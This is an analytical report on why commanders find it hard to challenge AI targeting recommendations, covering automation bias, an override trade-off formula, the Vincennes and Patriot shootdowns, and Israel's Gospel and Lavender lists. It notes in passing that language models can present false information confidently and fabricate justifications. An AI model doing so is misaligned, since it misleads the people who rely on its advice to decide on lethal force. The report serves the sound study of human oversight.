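# Why military commanders struggle to challenge or override AI recommendations

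## How an AI recommendation reaches a commander, and what overriding it requires

Military commanders increasingly work from software recommendations, such as a building to strike, an incoming object to treat as hostile, or a plan for the next day's operations. This kind of software, called a decision-support system, gives a person information, rankings or recommendations but formally leaves the decision to that person. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, says that these tools do not "make" decisions but often influence them significantly.

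*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s. The early ones used decision trees that specialists wrote by hand, so a user could in principle trace an output back to a rule. Many newer systems use machine learning, in which a model forms its internal rules by training on large numbers of examples. Users usually cannot see why such a system produced a given output, a problem known as opacity.

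An autonomous weapon, unlike a system that only makes recommendations, can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. A person is "in the loop" when nothing happens until that person approves, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A commander who receives recommendations is in the loop by definition. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University calls this a false sense of security, since putting a human in front of a machine does not automatically reduce the risk. The stakes can be very high. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) opens with the US bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 157 people.

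### From the sensor to the commander

Armed forces choose and attack targets through a procedure called the joint targeting cycle. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) lists the cycle's six phases: setting the commander's objectives, developing and prioritising targets, analysing the available weapons, assigning forces, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. AI tools are used mainly in target development, weapons analysis and mission execution.

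Suppose a force wants to stop rocket fire, and its software flags a warehouse as a rocket storage site. The steps in this example follow US practice and the kinds of product now on the market.

An AI recommendation begins with data from sensors and records. A satellite photographs the site, a drone films trucks in the yard, an antenna picks up phone calls nearby, and an older database entry gives the building's coordinates and function. Anything no sensor covered is missing from the start. A drone that passes at noon films the trucks but misses the families who shelter there at night. A database entry that is years out of date can look the same as a current one unless it includes its provenance, the record of where the information came from and how it was changed.

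Software then merges the feeds. MetaConstellation, made by the US company Palantir, takes in data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media. Image models find and track vehicles and buildings, language tools search text for people, places and intentions, and rules set by the user trigger alerts. Wood and colleagues, who rely on the companies' own accounts, also describe an audio tool from the firm Primer that filters out music and interference, translates Russian speech and summarizes it in a few bullet points. A system poorly trained on a dialect may treat a harmless local expression as suspicious, and the English summary may omit the original phrase and any doubt about its meaning.

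For the warehouse, the output might be a label and a number, such as "rocket store, 85%". The number roughly reflects how closely the site matches the training examples with that label. Some systems also attach advice. The ICRC contrasts an output that only classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle with one that identifies it as an enemy tank with 85% confidence, labels it a threat and recommends long-range artillery. The second output combines an identification, a judgement of threat and a choice of weapon. When different people handled those steps, each had a chance to raise a doubt. Holland Michel worries that the person at the end of a merged process can only approve or reject the whole package.

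The software is also meant to filter information, and this can help protect civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the volume of data and the speed of the targeting cycle make it extremely difficult to use unstructured material in a manual process. Palantir offers a tool that scans this material for signs of civilians or civilian infrastructure. If it works as intended, the warehouse file would contain facts that a human team had no time to find.

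An intelligence analyst then builds a target folder around the output. Target vetting, a check that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current, would naturally happen at this stage, but in US practice vetting by the wider intelligence agencies is optional. Commanders request it for targets that they think are at high risk of misidentification or that may have both civilian and military uses, because vetting everything would overwhelm the agencies. But a civilian building that an old record lists as a barracks looks like an ordinary military target, so commanders may not think to request the check that would expose the mistake.

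Next, the lawyer and the collateral damage specialists assess whether the strike would comply with the law of war and the force's own rules of engagement, and how many civilians it might harm. The law forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Dorsey argues that staffs increasingly turn this judgement into arithmetic, using casualty models, blast radii, risk matrices and cut-off values for the number of civilian deaths. She worries that AI will speed up this existing habit. The lawyer also relies on the folder's description of the building. If the building is wrongly recorded as a warehouse that is empty at night, the legal advice may be sound for that description but irrelevant to the actual target.

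Planners then rank the target against others, match it with aircraft and munitions, and condense the folder into a brief. The commander receives a draft list and can approve it, reject it or approve it with changes. By this point the warehouse may be one line among hundreds, with a priority, a weapon and a casualty estimate. Striking out that line can make the rest of the list ineffective, because planners choose targets in combination.

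The recommendation also reaches the commander with several people's approval. If the analyst, the lawyer and the planner all worked from the same label, their approvals look like corroboration but rest on one piece of evidence. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) applies here a finding of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people build a judgement from the information in front of them and treat what they cannot see as if it did not exist. The commander sees the recommendation on the screen but has to make an effort to find the discarded evidence, which is kept elsewhere.

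### Relying too much and relying too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two kinds of resulting error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a radar operator misses an aircraft that the software did not flag. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a commander approves a recommended strike on a warehouse full of families. Overriding the system can prevent only errors of commission, because in an error of omission the system gives the person nothing to reject.

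Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than the alternative. It can persist when people have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues stress that avoiding either aversion or over-reliance does not lead to the other. A person can have calibrated trust, which means relying on a system about as much as its reliability warrants.

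Both definitions depend on how much reliance the system's accuracy justified, so a bad outcome alone does not prove bias. A commander who accepts a recommendation from a system that is right 95 times in 100, with no sign that this case is different, has made a reasonable decision even if the building turns out to be a clinic. Showing automation bias requires something more, such as contrary evidence within reach that the commander ignored or did not look for. The way a recommendation is presented also affects how commanders respond to it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) names framing effects and confirmation bias as highly relevant to decision support. For example, a commander may react differently to "85% likely to be a rocket store" than to "a 15% chance that it is something else", although both carry the same information.

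### Four requirements for an override

A commander overrides a recommendation by rejecting or changing it before anyone acts on it. A commander who challenges a recommendation asks for evidence, a further check or a delay before deciding. Amoroso and colleagues propose that people who use these systems must be able to assess whether the machine's inferences are true, judge its advice carefully, foresee the effects of acting on it and filter it accordingly. The ICRC asks for similar things, including time to deliberate and a way to cross-check outputs. In practice, a commander needs time, independent evidence, enough knowledge of the system to doubt it, and the authority to override it.

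Overriding a recommendation requires time, which the next part of this section covers, and independent evidence, meaning evidence that does not come from the same data by the same route. A new photograph of the warehouse or a report from someone who has been inside would qualify, but a second officer's reading of the same screen would not. A written justification from the system would not qualify either, at least if the system runs on a large language model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that such models can present false information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

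In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) suggest that commanders ask what the system is for, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how its operators understand what it produces. These questions help because machine-learning systems tend to fail when conditions differ from those of their training. Their example is a model that identifies flooded buildings from the air. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily perform well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Knowing where the training images came from gives an officer a specific reason to doubt an output in a new region, which knowing only that the system is "95% accurate" does not.

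Test results give a system's error rate across many cases, but as Amoroso and colleagues point out, they do not show which individual outputs are wrong. Machines also make some errors that human perception would easily avoid, so long experience with human analysts' mistakes may be a poor guide to them. Some questions, such as where the enemy will move next, are ones that neither people nor machines can answer reliably, because more data cannot fully remove the uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues compare this to predicting the next toss of a fair coin.

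Operators have formal authority to override every decision-support system, but using it can be risky for them. According to Amoroso and colleagues, an operator who wrongly overrides the system will be blamed personally and probably suffer professionally, while one who follows bad advice can blame the AI. A cautious operator may therefore follow a recommendation despite privately doubting it.

These four things are not much help if different people hold them. The analyst may have seen the odd photograph and know how the software tends to behave, while the commander has the power to reject the target but never hears about either. Unless the analyst's doubts reach the commander as reliably as the recommendation does, the person with the formal right to override it is the one least able to see a reason to.

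### Imposed and chosen time pressure

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between inherent and induced scarcity of time. Inherent scarcity comes from the threat itself. A nuclear missile, for example, typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and the defender cannot extend that time. A force creates induced scarcity for itself when it raises its operational tempo, the rate at which it makes decisions and acts on them. Their example comes from press reports on Israeli targeting in Gaza, in which a source said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

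Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI in nuclear early warning would leave leaders more time to think, as advocates argue, by processing information faster. An error could start a nuclear war, so someone must check every output, and the system's opacity slows the check. If the software saves three minutes and verification takes four, the leader loses a minute. The objection is sound, but it depends on how long checks took under the older method, and the paper gives no measurements of checking time for either method.

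When time pressure is a choice, it often comes from the volume of recommendations. A reviewer with 100 recommendations in a ten-hour shift has six minutes for each, even if every target is a fixed building that will still be there next week. The commander can relieve this pressure by slowing down or adding reviewers. The ICRC notes that reducing tempo to allow "tactical patience" is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

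Real time pressure is not always easy to distinguish from pressure a force has chosen. A force may speed up because it fears that a faster enemy will win, and its officers will then feel that the pace is forced on them. It helps to ask what would happen if a particular decision waited an hour. The pressure is real if a mobile launcher would fire and drive away in that time, but the force has chosen it if the target is a warehouse that would be struck an hour later.

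Skill can make up some of the shortage. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* argues that a commander with practical wisdom and honest self-reflection may quickly settle on a minimally responsible course of action. That seems right for choosing among known options, but skill helps less when the commander is missing a fact, such as who is inside the building.

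### When overriding does more good than harm

Kahn uses aircraft carrier takeoffs to show that overriding an automated system can reduce safety, even when the human is an elite pilot. When a US Navy F/A-18 takes off by catapult, pilots keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual correction makes a crash more likely.

A simple inequality captures the trade-off. Compare a force that accepts every recommendation with one whose reviewer rejects some of them. Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of correct ones that the reviewer also rejects. Let C be the cost of a wrong action and K the cost of losing a right one. Overriding helps on balance if

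p·d·C > (1−p)·f·K

The left side is the average harm the reviewer prevents per recommendation, and the right side is the average benefit the reviewer loses by rejecting correct recommendations. Suppose there are 1,000 recommendations, with hypothetical values of p = 5%, d = 40% and f = 10%. The reviewer catches 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations and rejects 95 of the 950 correct ones. Overriding therefore does more good than harm only if 20C is greater than 95K, or C is more than 4.75 times K. About five in six of the reviewer's 115 rejections are mistakes.

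The result shifts a good deal with the assumptions, which are again illustrative:

| Case, per 1,000 recommendations | p | d | f | Errors caught | Correct advice lost | C must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5% | 40% | 10% | 20 | 95 | 4.75 K |
| Reviewer with better evidence | 5% | 80% | 10% | 40 | 95 | 2.4 K |
| Reviewer who rejects at random | 5% | 10% | 10% | 5 | 95 | 19 K |
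| More accurate machine | 1% | 40% | 10% | 4 | 99 | 24.75 K |
| Less accurate machine | 20% | 40% | 10% | 80 | 80 | 1 K |

A reviewer's value depends on the ratio of d to f, which measures how well they can tell bad advice from good. Time, evidence and knowledge of the system help by raising that ratio. A reviewer who has authority but lacks these is closer to the random reviewer, whose rejections are worthwhile only where a wrong action does 19 times as much harm as losing a right one.

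K and C vary from case to case. If the commander wrongly spares the warehouse today, the force can usually strike it tomorrow, so K is small, while C may be dozens of civilian lives. Overriding therefore makes sense even on fairly weak suspicion. For a ship's captain with an aircraft closing in, K may be the ship and its crew, and C the passengers of an airliner. K and C are then of the same order of magnitude, and a reviewer no better than the one in the starting example would do more harm than good. If the commander challenges the recommendation instead of overriding it, and a ten-minute check confirms the target, the force has lost only ten minutes. K therefore shrinks to the harm caused by the delay, and d probably rises.

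The share of recommendations that are wrong, p, can be far higher than a detector's error rate in tests if the event in question is rare. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has been false, however good the sensors were. Lowering p may also lower d, the share of wrong recommendations that users catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

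## Air defence: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

Air defence crews used computers to sort targets in combat decades before machine learning reached the battlefield, and official inquiries have examined some of their worst mistakes in detail. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people on board. In 2003 US Army Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly jets and killed three aircrew. In both cases, rule-based software sorted radar tracks using criteria that engineers had written by hand.

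### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers and displays and can track many aircraft at once. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Airlines shared the Bandar Abbas airfield with the Iranian military, which had recently moved F-14 fighters there. US intelligence had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday.

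The timeline below comes from the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded about the airliner | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
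| 06:47 | First detection at 47 miles, transponder code Mode III 6760 | An operator labels the track "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 2,500 feet and climbing, 44 miles away | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
| 06:49 | About 4,000 feet, 40 miles away | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles, still only Mode III 6760 | The identification supervisor reports a Mode II code and a possible F-14 |
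| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles. One officer calls out that the aircraft may be a commercial flight, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge him |
| 06:52 | 9,200 feet at 22 miles | The captain holds fire as the aircraft passes 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles, 12,000 feet at 14 miles | The captain hears that the aircraft is descending and speeding up |
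| 06:54 | 12,950 feet at 10 miles | The captain turns the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

The crew made two errors, one about the airliner's transponder code and one about its altitude. A transponder answers a radio query with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, but any aircraft can use Mode III. Aegis attached only a Mode III code to the airliner throughout the flight. The Mode II code appeared on a separate device, which read replies from a distance that an operator set by hand. The identification supervisor set that distance for the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas and did not change it for almost 90 seconds as the plane flew on. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft parked at the airfield, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The supervisor had probably matched a real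 signal to the wrong aircraft.

The ship's intelligence linked the code to Iranian F-14s. Another crew member then typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen that the senior officers used, so the screen showed a person's mistaken inference alongside the radar data.

The altitude error is harder to explain. The officers' main source for the descent was the tactical information coordinator, who kept calling out updates on the ship's voice circuit, eventually shouting them, although his own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously bends new data to fit a story he already believes. Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have read out the range, which really was falling, and listeners may have taken it for altitude. Some testimony clearly drew on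 later events, since one supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner reached only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

Anyone who checked the altitude readout could have caught the error, but the large screens could not show altitude in real time, so officers had to read it from a small display at each console. Captain Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on his air warfare adviser for the air picture. The adviser passed on the spoken reports without checking the altitude readout directly in front of him, and later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them."

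Aboard the Sides, another US ship 18 miles away, two operators took the aircraft for a civilian pilgrimage flight, and the captain decided that it posed no threat. The published timeline records no message telling Rogers of either judgement. The regional headquarters that approved the engagement had no usable live data link, so it could not check the Vincennes's report of an F-14. Its approval therefore rested entirely on what Rogers's own crew had told it.

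The crew's version persisted after the engagement. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially told the public that the plane was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

### Did Aegis identify the airliner as civilian?

Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes case as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output, but the inquiry does not support this account. The radar could not show its operators how large an aircraft was, and Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. The only identities on the track were ones people had given it, first "unknown-assumed enemy" and then "F-14".

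The Mode III code did not identify the aircraft as civilian, because Iranian military aircraft had used every transponder mode and at times flew along airline routes. Aegis held accurate data that fitted an airliner and contradicted the reported dive. The crew had no computer identification to reject, and those who called out a descent seem to have believed that they were reading the system correctly. Distrust of the computer therefore explains little of what happened. The Vincennes is a better example of correct data failing to reach the person with the authority to stop the engagement.

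The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether accurate data would have changed the outcome. In the US Department of Defense report, Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe considered that unlikely because the aircraft was still closing on the ship, was not answering warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. Rogers had held fire at 20 miles because he lacked electronic evidence of a fighter, which suggests that he was still open to contrary information. But he had known of the possible threat for only about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided, and Crist estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide.

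### Patriot's automatic mode

The captain of the Vincennes had to turn a key before the ship could fire its missiles. Patriot, the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, also needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He argues that the mode suited Safeguard but not the crowded lower sky, where a computer is more likely to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The 1991 Gulf War changed that, because incoming ballistic missiles left crews too little time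 to manage each step. By 2002, according to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, official guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

The default mode determines what happens when an operator hesitates. In semi-automatic mode the system does not fire while the operator waits, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless the operator becomes confident enough to intervene in time. Automatic mode may be the right choice during a mass missile attack, when many people could die if the operator freezes, but it is a poor one when most of the objects overhead are friendly.

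### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The first of the two jets was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 23:48 GMT on 22 March 2003. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, reports that the Tornado had just begun its descent when a Patriot crew, on watch for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. Such missiles home in on radars, so the crew appeared to be the target. They queried the track's transponder and got no answer. With about one minute to decide, they fired in self-defence. Both men in the Tornado died.

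Patriot's computer classified tracks by flight profile and other features, including the lack of a transponder reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's path changed. The crew had trained on generic threats and had not learned to recognise false alarms.

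The crew also lacked information that other units had. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, which might have helped them recognise a friendly jet with a dead transponder. They also had no codes loaded for one of the two main transponder modes. Those codes might not have helped, because the board thought the most likely fault on the Tornado was a power failure, which could have disabled every mode, and nothing in the cockpit warned the aircrew.

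US and British officials emphasised different causes. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and judged that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the training. Both accounts can be true, because a crew can follow its procedures and still kill the wrong people if following them means trusting a bad classification.

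After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode, so the system could select a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. The second shootdown happened under this arrangement.

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to their carrier. By Hawley's account, interference between radars created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor used its own seeker to home in on one of the F/A-18s and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

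Central Command's summary describes the start differently from Hawley. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes it as saying that two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile and that the command centre then ordered one of them to launch status. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the summary says that a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile. Hawley's version starts with a false track that matched no real object. In both versions, headquarters treated a wrong classification as fact. The two batteries' matching reports looked like confirmation, but if interference caused them, they were not independent.

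An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he did not stop the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls that hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted. His objection seems right, since the director did not know he was ordering a shot and had only the missile's flight time to realise that he had.

Which mode each battery was using is less clear. CSET says that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. That fits the British description of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado but conflicts with Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown. If CSET is right about the Tornado, requiring approval did not save the jet, because the crew approved the computer's recommendation.

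### Rare missiles and many friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

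In the 2003 war, Patriot wrongly targeted two jets in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. The error rate per radar observation was even lower, because several batteries could see the same flight. But Patriot fired on only eleven objects in all, nine missiles and two jets, so about 18% of its engagements were mistakes. The rates differ so much because real threats were rare. An operator who knew only that the system was nearly always right would have trusted it far too much on the few occasions when it proposed to fire.

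The board found that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but suited this war poorly. It also criticised the military transponder system, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and the weak links between air defence units, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone".

Some Patriot crews wondered whether the incoming ballistic missiles on their screens were real, and sometimes they were not, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The Register (2004) quotes someone who was with a crew when a technician from Raytheon, which makes Patriot, ran in shouting at them not to shoot.

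### How monitoring wears down skill

The Army asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns after Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, circulated a question about how to keep crews alert. Vane described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Hawley starts with how automation changes the operator's job. A person who runs an engagement by hand keeps track of what is in the sky because the work requires it. Someone who watches a computer do the same work has less to do and more indicators to monitor. Long stretches without error make checking seem pointless, so the operator checks less. When something goes wrong, the operator notices late and needs more time to work out what is happening than a one-minute decision allows. Operators also get less hands-on practice, so their skill fades over months and years. A machine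 that performs better gives them even fewer chances to practise the judgement they would need to overrule it.

Automation can therefore increase the training operators need, because they must understand both the air battle and how the software reaches its conclusions. After 1991 the Army instead cut training, leaving mostly rote drills, and used less experienced crews. Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a senior specialist on the Army's later investigation told him he had predicted everything that happened in 2003. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever formal powers the operators have.

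The Patriot cases only partly support the argument that operators lose skill during long periods of monitoring. Crews with short, rote training may never have learned to question a track. Hawley reports no tests of the same operators before and after long periods of monitoring, so the shootdowns do not show whether crews had lost this skill or never learned it.

Aviation gives a closer example of fading skill. CSET describes Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice disrupted the aircraft's speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. Some analysts blamed years of reliance on automation for weakening pilots' skills. But the cockpit also gave the pilots so many warnings that the problem was hard to recognise, so poor design may account for much of the failure.

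Hawley would keep the automation because, he says, operators who intervene too much during a large salvo of ballistic missiles could be overwhelmed and let missiles through. But he doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated weapon. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. The two positions are closer than they seem, because the board also wanted new software and displays, and Hawley's complaint about automatic mode was that it gave operators very few points at which they could influence an engagement. More control would help much more if it gave operators real work to do during an engagement than if it only added another screen to watch.

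### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, first responded to the F/A-18 shootdown by taking away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. A battery then needed specific permission from the Air Force for each shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. The restriction did no harm because no more Iraqi missiles came, but it could have done a great deal against an enemy with missiles left to fire. Similar limits were still in place in 2017.

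The Army later added oversight to the decisions that lead to a launch. It included incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught operators how to query the system to confirm or disprove a classification. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system is sometimes wrong. But training did not become much longer, and routine reassignments still moved operators out of their jobs before they became truly proficient.

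There is little evidence of how well these reforms worked. Patriot fired no more shots in that war, so the lack of further accidents does not show that the new procedures were effective. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in later tests of software upgrades, especially when a test departed from its script and operators met a situation they had not trained for. He gives no error rates, so we cannot tell whether the errors became less common. His report suggests that crews learned to handle the particular failures of 2003 better than unfamiliar ones.

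### What carries over to machine learning

Several of these problems arise however the software classifies a target. When threats are rare, a high share of alarms are false, whether engineers wrote the criteria or a model learned them. People lose alertness when they monitor any machine that is usually right. A veto with a one-minute limit is just as hard to use with either kind of software, and people can misreport a learned system's output aloud as easily as the Vincennes crew misreported the altitude of Flight 655.

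Faults were easier to find and fix in rule-based systems. British investigators could point to the criteria that the Tornado had met and recommend tighter ones. A machine-learning model may have no written criterion to tighten, and retraining it could change its behaviour on other targets. On the Vincennes, a glance at the rising altitude reading would have helped, but an officer who doubts a learned label such as "missile launcher" may have no such number to check. Unlike Aegis, a modern classifier might also judge aircraft type, and a crew could then make the mistake that Kahn and colleagues wrongly attribute to the Vincennes crew.

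*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats Aegis and Patriot as forerunners of AI weapons. It argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems rather than operator problems, and that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a force fields a system. Patriot's broad criteria and all-or-nothing automatic mode support this, as does the standby order, an improvised fix that turned an instruction to prepare into an instruction to fire. But the Army changed its training and chain of approval years after fielding Patriot, and the adviser on the Vincennes had the correct altitude in front of him. Better design would have made both crews' jobs easier, but someone would still have needed to check.

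Extreme time pressure is the feature of these cases that applies least to selecting targets from a list. Rogers and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed that something was about to hit them, which is rarely true of staff reviewing a list of buildings to strike.

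## Israeli target lists in Gaza: Gospel and Lavender

After the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military bombed Gaza so heavily that it began to run out of approved targets. Two AI-supported systems helped it find more. Gospel proposes buildings and equipment to strike, and Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The officers who reviewed these lists describe time pressure that came mostly from their own side.

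Some of the pressure for more targets came from Israel's political leadership. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had struck 15,000, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

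### What Gospel does

Israeli analysts had long kept a "target bank", a list of coordinates for tunnels, rocket sites and other military targets. For the Washington Post article *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, Dwoskin (2024) interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the military's systems. They said analysts once needed at least two independent sources for each entry, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it.

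Gospel combines the results of hundreds of smaller algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks. One of them learned to spot a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. A former officer said such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets the targets that Gospel proposes, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the target bank. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

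Senior commanders could not easily tell which targets came from the software. An analyst could click through to the data behind a prediction, but the daily reports to commanders did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from a human source's. One former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew the difference. A commander who wanted to challenge a target therefore did not know enough about its source to know what to ask. The source mattered because an internal audit had found that some of the Arabic-language tools misread slang. Hamas used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and one system could not tell which was meant.

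Human Rights Watch (2024), drawing on media reports, lists "power targets" among Gospel's outputs, meaning civilian structures that the military strikes to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. A reviewer who confirms that Gospel has identified the right building still hasn't established whether the military should bomb it.

### How Lavender turns a score into a list

Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, Rehak says that it uses positive-unlabeled learning. The developers start with a small group of confirmed militants and a much larger group of people whose status they do not know. The model identifies features that the confirmed militants share, then scores everyone else by how closely they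 match. The features reportedly include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Many civilians also do these things, especially during a war.

The method's training data contain no confirmed civilians, so developers need a separate check to find out how many civilians the model scores too high.

A score does not identify anyone as a target until someone sets a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system scores a million people, of whom 30,000 really belong to an armed group:

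| Threshold | Members listed | Non-members listed | Total names | Share wrong | Share wrong among newly added names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15,000 | 970 | 15,970 | 6% | – |
| 80 | 22,500 | 4,850 | 27,350 | 18% | 34% |
| 70 | 27,000 | 19,400 | 46,400 | 42% | 76% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 nearly triples the list but multiplies the errors by 20. The last column matters most to an officer who needs more targets today, because it shows that the extra names are much less reliable than the list as a whole.

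Officers lowered the threshold when they ran short of targets, according to *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. One of them, a senior officer identified as B., said that the list peaked at 37,000 people and that its length depended on "where you set the bar". When the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system also listed police officers and civil defence workers.

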